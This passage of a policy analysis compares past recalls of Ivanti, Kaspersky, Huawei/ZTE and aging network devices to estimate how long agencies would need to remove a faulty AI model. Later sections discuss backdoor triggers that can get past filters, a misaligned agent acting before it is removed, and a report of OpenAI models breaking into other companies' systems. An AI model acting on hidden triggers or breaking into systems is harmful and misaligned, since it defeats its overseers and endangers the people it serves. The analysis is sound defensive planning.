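CISA's orders do not cover the military, so the headquarters that defended the Defense Department's networks issued nine orders of its own in seven weeks. DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD’s Actions to Mitigate Ivanti Connect Secure* (2025), by the Department's inspector general, found that most of the organisations it reviewed had complied. One, unnamed in the published version, had wrongly told headquarters that it had no Ivanti Connect Secure devices, relying on a network scan that missed them. Staff who checked the inventory also missed them, because the records listed the devices under Juniper, which made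 them when the organisation bought them. An agency could miss a recalled model in the same way if its records named only the Palantir product that contained it.

Other military organisations complained to the auditors that the orders used inconsistent product names. Headquarters had also sent the unclassified orders over a classified network that some of the offices that had to act could not easily access. People could act on a recall notice faster if it listed every name under which companies sell the model and went out on a network they use.

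### Kaspersky software

On September 13, 2017, the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, fearing that the Russian government could exploit it. The directive, *BOD 17-01* (now published by CISA), gave agencies 30 days to find the software, 60 to write a plan and 90 to begin removing it, but set no date for finishing.

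About six small agencies missed the 30-day deadline because they could not scan their own networks, according to Nextgov's *Government Has Completed Phase Two of Kaspersky Ban* (2017). The first scans found Kaspersky software at about 15% of the agencies they covered. Most of those agencies had not bought it directly. It had come bundled with larger purchases, which made it harder to track, Fortune (2017) reported.

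Homeland Security told Forbes that by April 9, 2018, 208 days after the directive, every agency had confirmed that it had no Kaspersky software or had taken action to remove it (Brewster, 2019, *Kaspersky Software Lingers On Sensitive Government Systems 2 Years After U.S. Ban*). In May 2018, the Homeland Security secretary, Kirstjen Nielsen, told senators that some contractors' systems still had the software, and that many contractors had not known it was in their products or supply chains (Nextgov, 2018, *Kaspersky is Off All Federal Networks but Remains on Contractor Systems*).

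The directive did not cover Kaspersky code that other companies had built into their products. Congress banned that code too, starting October 1, 2018, but provided no money to replace the routers and firewalls that contained it. An official quoted in The Daily Beast's *U.S. Government Can’t Get Controversial Kaspersky Lab Software Off Its Networks* expected the work to take "way longer than a year".

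The official was right. In August 2019 the security company Expanse told Forbes it had detected Kaspersky software on two military networks, eight other government networks and the networks of 14 defence contractors. Expanse had watched for traffic to Kaspersky's servers, and its staff believed most of the software was inside other companies' products. Nineteen US government agencies were still contacting Kaspersky's update servers on November 30, 2024, according to Bitsight's *The Aftermath of the Kaspersky Ban*. Some of these may be state or local agencies, which the federal ban did not cover.

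### Huawei and ZTE equipment

In 2020 Congress created a programme to pay smaller telephone and internet companies to remove equipment made by the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE from their networks. The networks are private rather than government systems, but the programme has unusually good public records of its cost and progress.

The approved cost was $4.98 billion, but Congress at first provided $1.9 billion. In 2022 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which runs the programme, could therefore offer companies only 39.5% of what they needed, according to an FCC notice. Congress authorised the remaining $3.08 billion in December 2024. The FCC borrowed it from the Treasury, and an auction of radio frequencies in June 2026 raised enough to repay the loan, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction*.

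After the program was fully funded, most companies had a new deadline of May 8, 2026. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) shows that companies had finished 53 of 126 projects, or 42%, by June 15. Most of the remaining projects had extensions. One large company, Level 3, has until May 2027.

Only 13 projects were complete in December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). The jump to 53 in six months suggests that lack of money had held the work back, though the approaching deadline probably helped too, and some companies had already been working for years. Other obstacles remained despite the funding. In the latest progress reports, about 35% of companies had trouble getting new equipment, 15% were short of workers, 15% had lost time to weather and 11%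 were waiting for permits or site access.

### Network devices past their support date

In February 2026 CISA ordered civilian agencies to remove "edge devices", such as routers and firewalls at the boundary of a network, once their makers stop supplying security updates. GovCIO Media & Research's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices* explains that agencies had to list the devices by May 5. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, agencies have 12 months to remove the devices on a list that CISA supplies, 18 months to remove any others they find, and 24 months to set up a permanent process for replacing devices before support ends. Agencies bear most of the cost.

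The earliest removal deadline is February 5, 2027, so it is too soon to judge the result. Agencies have been slow with a similar task, completing inventories of other networked devices such as building controls and laboratory equipment, which were due by September 2024. Two years later, 15 of 22 agencies had an inventory and only seven had met all the requirements, according to GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026).

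The long timetable suits equipment that is ageing but not under attack. In 2025, when attackers were exploiting flaws in Cisco devices, CISA issued an emergency order to disconnect any of the devices that were past their support date. CISA still sets very short deadlines when it knows of attacks. On Tuesday, October 27, 2026, it gave agencies until Thursday to deal with flaws in PHP, a language that many websites run on (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

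Deadlines alone are weak evidence of how long removal takes. More than 75% of civilian agencies missed a CISA deadline for securing their cloud services (Starks, 2026, *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*). The inspector general who found this said CISA had no power to make agencies carry out its directives.

| What agencies or companies had to remove | Deadline | Latest known result | Money |
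|---|---|---|---|
| Ivanti devices | About 2 days to disconnect | CISA repeated the order a week later for any agency that had not complied | Free upgrade |
| Kaspersky-branded software | 90 days to begin | Every civilian agency reported no software or action to remove it by day 208 | Agencies' own budgets |
| Kaspersky code in other products | October 1, 2018 | Traces on government networks in 2019, and possibly in 2024 | None for replacements |
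| Huawei and ZTE equipment | One year from first payment, later reset and extended | 53 of 126 projects complete by June 2026 | $1.9 billion, then another $3.08 billion |
| Edge devices past their support date | 12 to 18 months | First removal deadline is February 2027 | Mostly agencies' own budgets |

### Why the times differ so much

Removal took much longer when companies had built the product deeply into other systems. Kaspersky gives the fairest comparison, because the supplier, the customers and the period were the same. Civilian agencies dealt with the branded software in about seven months, but Kaspersky code inside other companies' products was still turning up years later. A model that an agency's staff use directly is more like the branded software, and one inside an integrator's product is more like the embedded code.

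Removal time also depended on the available substitutes. Agencies could buy another company's antivirus program, or repair an Ivanti device and put it back. A rural telephone company had to order new radio equipment and install it while keeping its customers connected. Replacing a model is easier in this respect because it often needs no new equipment.

The effects of funding and of how deeply equipment is embedded are hard to separate, because deeply embedded equipment also costs more to replace. The Huawei and ZTE programme had problems with both, and five cases are too few to measure how much each contributed. The Ivanti order avoided both problems by requiring less of agencies, which had to stop using the devices before they had a permanent solution. An agency can do the same with an AI model only if its staff can work without it for a while.

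### Adding up the steps

The time from finding a fault to knowing that the model has gone is:

**decision and notice + the slowest system's inventory, rework, testing, approval and cutover + confirmation**

Removal time ends when the model is last used, so it normally excludes the time spent confirming that removal is complete. But confirmation can reveal that removal was incomplete. If administrators believe they finished on day 40 but find a forgotten copy answering requests on day 60, the removal time is at least 60 days.

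The following example assumes that the notice arrives on the day of the decision and that the agency keeps using the old model until a replacement is ready. In an unprepared agency, the slowest system needs 30 days for inventory, 45 for rework, 30 for testing, 90 for approval and 14 for cutover:

30 + 45 + 30 + 90 + 14 = 209 days

The 30 days for inventory match the Kaspersky directive, and the 90 days for approval match an old estimate of how long the Defense Department's cloud review takes. The other three figures are assumptions. The total is close to the roughly 220 days the Department took to remove Claude, but this does not confirm the individual figures, because their errors could cancel out.

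Removal would take less time if the agency had prepared. A gateway would cut inventory and cutover to a day each. If the agency had already adapted and approved a fallback, it would need only two days of tests to check that the fallback does not share the fault.

| Step | No preparation | Gateway only | Approved fallback only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 30 days | 1 day | 30 days | 1 day |
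| Rework | 45 days | 45 days | 0 | 0 |
| Testing | 30 days | 30 days | 2 days | 2 days |
| Approval | 90 days | 90 days | 0 | 0 |
| Cutover | 14 days | 1 day | 14 days | 1 day |
| **Total** | **209 days** | **167 days** | **46 days** | **4 days** |

The fallback saves 163 days and the gateway saves 42, so an agency that can set up only one should usually choose the fallback. This applies only if the fallback can do the slowest system's work, since a model that the agency has approved only for summarising letters will not help an intelligence system.

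Approval is the longest step, at 43% of the unprepared total. An agency can shorten the wait without weakening the review by starting it on the first day, while other staff do the inventory, rework and testing. Those three steps take 105 days, so a 90-day review would finish before they do, and the total would fall to 105 + 14 = 119 days. Officials may reasonably want to see test results before they give approval, and if the last 30 days of the review had to wait for those results, the total would be 149 days.

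When an agency is well prepared, giving notice can become the slowest step. The Air Force Research Laboratory's contractors received their formal notice 98 days after the Pentagon's second memo on removing Claude. A similar delay would extend the 4-day removal to 102 days, and no gateway or fallback could shorten the wait for notice.

Confirming the removal adds less risk than removing the model but can take longer, because a rare use may not appear in the logs for months. An agency can reduce the risk during that wait by blocking the old model everywhere.

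### Why an average misleads

If an agency has 40 systems that use a recalled model, and 30 of them stop using it in 10 days, nine in 60 days and one in 209 days, the average is about 26 days. But on day 26, ten systems are still running the faulty model. The agency's removal time is 209 days, because the fault can do harm until the last system stops using the model.

The system that takes longest to switch to another model may also be the most dangerous. Staff can replace the model behind an office chatbot quickly because little depends on it, whereas a targeting system needs more testing because mistakes could kill people. Knowing that 39 of 40 systems have replaced the model is therefore not enough to judge whether the fortieth could still do serious damage.

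Large removals also tend to finish late, even when each system is likely to finish on time. If each of the 40 systems has a 5% chance of missing the deadline, and the delays are unrelated, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. Real delays are often related, for instance when one security office reviews every system, and this makes long delays across many systems more likely. A useful progress report would therefore list the remaining systems, what each one does and what is delaying it.

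### Ranges for four situations

The table gives separate times for stopping a model without a replacement and for replacing it while the work continues. Both times are for an agency that cooperates but has prepared little. "Observed" means a real case supports the figure, and "inferred" means the figure comes from the steps involved or from other kinds of technology.

| Situation | Stop without a replacement | Replace while work continues | Evidence |
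|---|---|---|---|
| Service on the developer's servers | Minutes to 2 days | Days to 2 months | Stopping: observed. Replacing: inferred |
| Government cloud | Hours to 1 week | 1 week to 4 months | Stopping: partly observed. Replacing: inferred |
| Integrator's system on a classified network | 1 day to 4 weeks | 5 to 9 months | Stopping: inferred. Replacing: one observed case, with an inferred range around it |
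| Weapons or field equipment | 1 day to several months | 1 to 4 years | Inferred for AI, from cases involving other equipment |

The upper estimate for stopping a service on the developer's servers is about two days, based on the faulty GPT-4o update. OpenAI took that long after its first fix to finish returning users to the earlier version. Customers need longer to adapt their software to a new model. The estimate of two months for this roughly matches the 60 days' notice that Anthropic gives before retiring a model.

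Evidence on how long it takes to stop using a model in a government cloud is partial, because it comes mostly from civilian agencies' announcements about blocking Claude. Replacing the model could take a week if the cloud company already offers another one in the same approved service and the agency's prompts are simple. It could take four months if the agency needs a new service, which has to be assessed before the agency runs its own tests.

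The estimate of five to nine months for classified systems relies heavily on one case, the removal of Claude, which took about seven months. Five months seems possible if contractors get earlier notice. Removal could take nine months if a system has more custom workflows or approval is slower. One case is not enough to estimate how often a removal would fall outside this range, and a department that doubted the reported fault might not start the removal at all.

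Stopping a classified model should be much quicker than replacing it. The four weeks include time to find copies in other systems, such as test machines and contractors' networks. The Ivanti audit suggests that even four weeks may be too short if an organisation's records use the wrong name.

Removal time varies most for weapons and field equipment. A commander can order crews to stop using a model within a day if they can switch it off without disabling the equipment, much as the Navy grounded the V-22. Deleting the copies could take months if some are on submarines or at remote bases. A replacement may need new hardware, safety trials and time in a maintenance yard. The military's complex redesigns of obsolete parts averaged 644 days, so replacing a model could plausibly take one to four years. A model that only advises the crew could be much quicker to replace than one that helps to steer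 a missile.

### How fast a fault could do harm

Some faults do harm gradually. For example, if a system handled 1,000 intelligence reports a day and a fault made it seriously misread one in 200, it would make five serious mistakes a day, or about 20 over a 4-day removal and 1,045 over a 209-day one. Staff could correct some of these mistakes later if the agency kept the original reports, but not any that someone had already acted on.

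A planted backdoor may do nothing for months and then cause great damage in a few seconds. If the chance that an attacker uses it is 1% each day, the chance of at least one use is about 4% over 4 days, 37% over 46 days and 88% over 209 days. Nobody knows the true daily chance for a backdoor in a military model, and it would not stay constant. It would probably rise as soon as attackers learned that the agency had found the backdoor and was about to remove it.

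After Ivanti announced its flaws, attempts to exploit them increased exponentially, according to the security company Mandiant, which DoD OIG cites. Within three weeks, some attackers had worked out how to avoid the early protections. Attacking a model on an isolated network is harder because the attacker must first get the trigger inside, perhaps in an ordinary document. Even so, before publishing details, a developer should warn the people who can stop the model. Hundreds of contractors may need the warning, which makes a leak likely, so the agency should be ready to cut off the most exposed systems when it sends the notice.

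A misaligned model could also act before anyone could remove it. The OpenAI models that broke into other companies' systems in July 2026 did so without an outsider triggering them. An agent with access to email, code or databases can take thousands of actions in a day, so a replacement that takes 209 days is far too slow unless the agency first removes that access.

### What interim restrictions can achieve

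An agency can reduce the danger long before it removes the model. It can disconnect the model from tools and live databases, so that the model produces text for a person to read but cannot act. It can also limit the model to low-stakes work, allow fewer users, or require a second person to check each answer. Most of these changes take hours or days because they leave the model in place.

Checks work best against ordinary mistakes. In the example above, if staff caught 80% of the five serious errors a day, one a day would remain, for a total of 209 instead of 1,045 during the unprepared removal. But checking 1,000 reports a day at five minutes each takes about 83 hours, or ten full-time staff. An agency without enough staff could check only the reports that might lead to an arrest or a strike, and leave the rest until later.

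Restrictions are much less reliable against someone who is trying to get around them. CISA's first protections for the Ivanti devices lasted 12 days before it ordered agencies to disconnect the devices. A filter for a backdoor's trigger phrase could fail just as quickly if the attacker had planted a second trigger, or if the model also responded to a misspelling of the phrase. Against a backdoor, removing the model's access to tools and sensitive data is safer than filtering, because it limits what the model can do whatever the trigger is.

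People may also stop following the restrictions. The military organisation that overlooked its Ivanti devices later won an emergency exception to reconnect them until it could replace them. It had agreed to limit how long they stayed connected, but staff exceeded the limit. The office between the organisation and headquarters assumed that headquarters was checking. Headquarters had the data to do so but no process for using it.

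An agency that keeps a recalled model under restrictions should enforce them in software wherever it can, for example by removing the model's database password instead of telling staff not to search the database with it. One named official should check the logs every week, and the exception should end on a fixed date unless a more senior official renews it. If the agency cannot replace the model by then, it should have to show why using the model is still safer than working without it.
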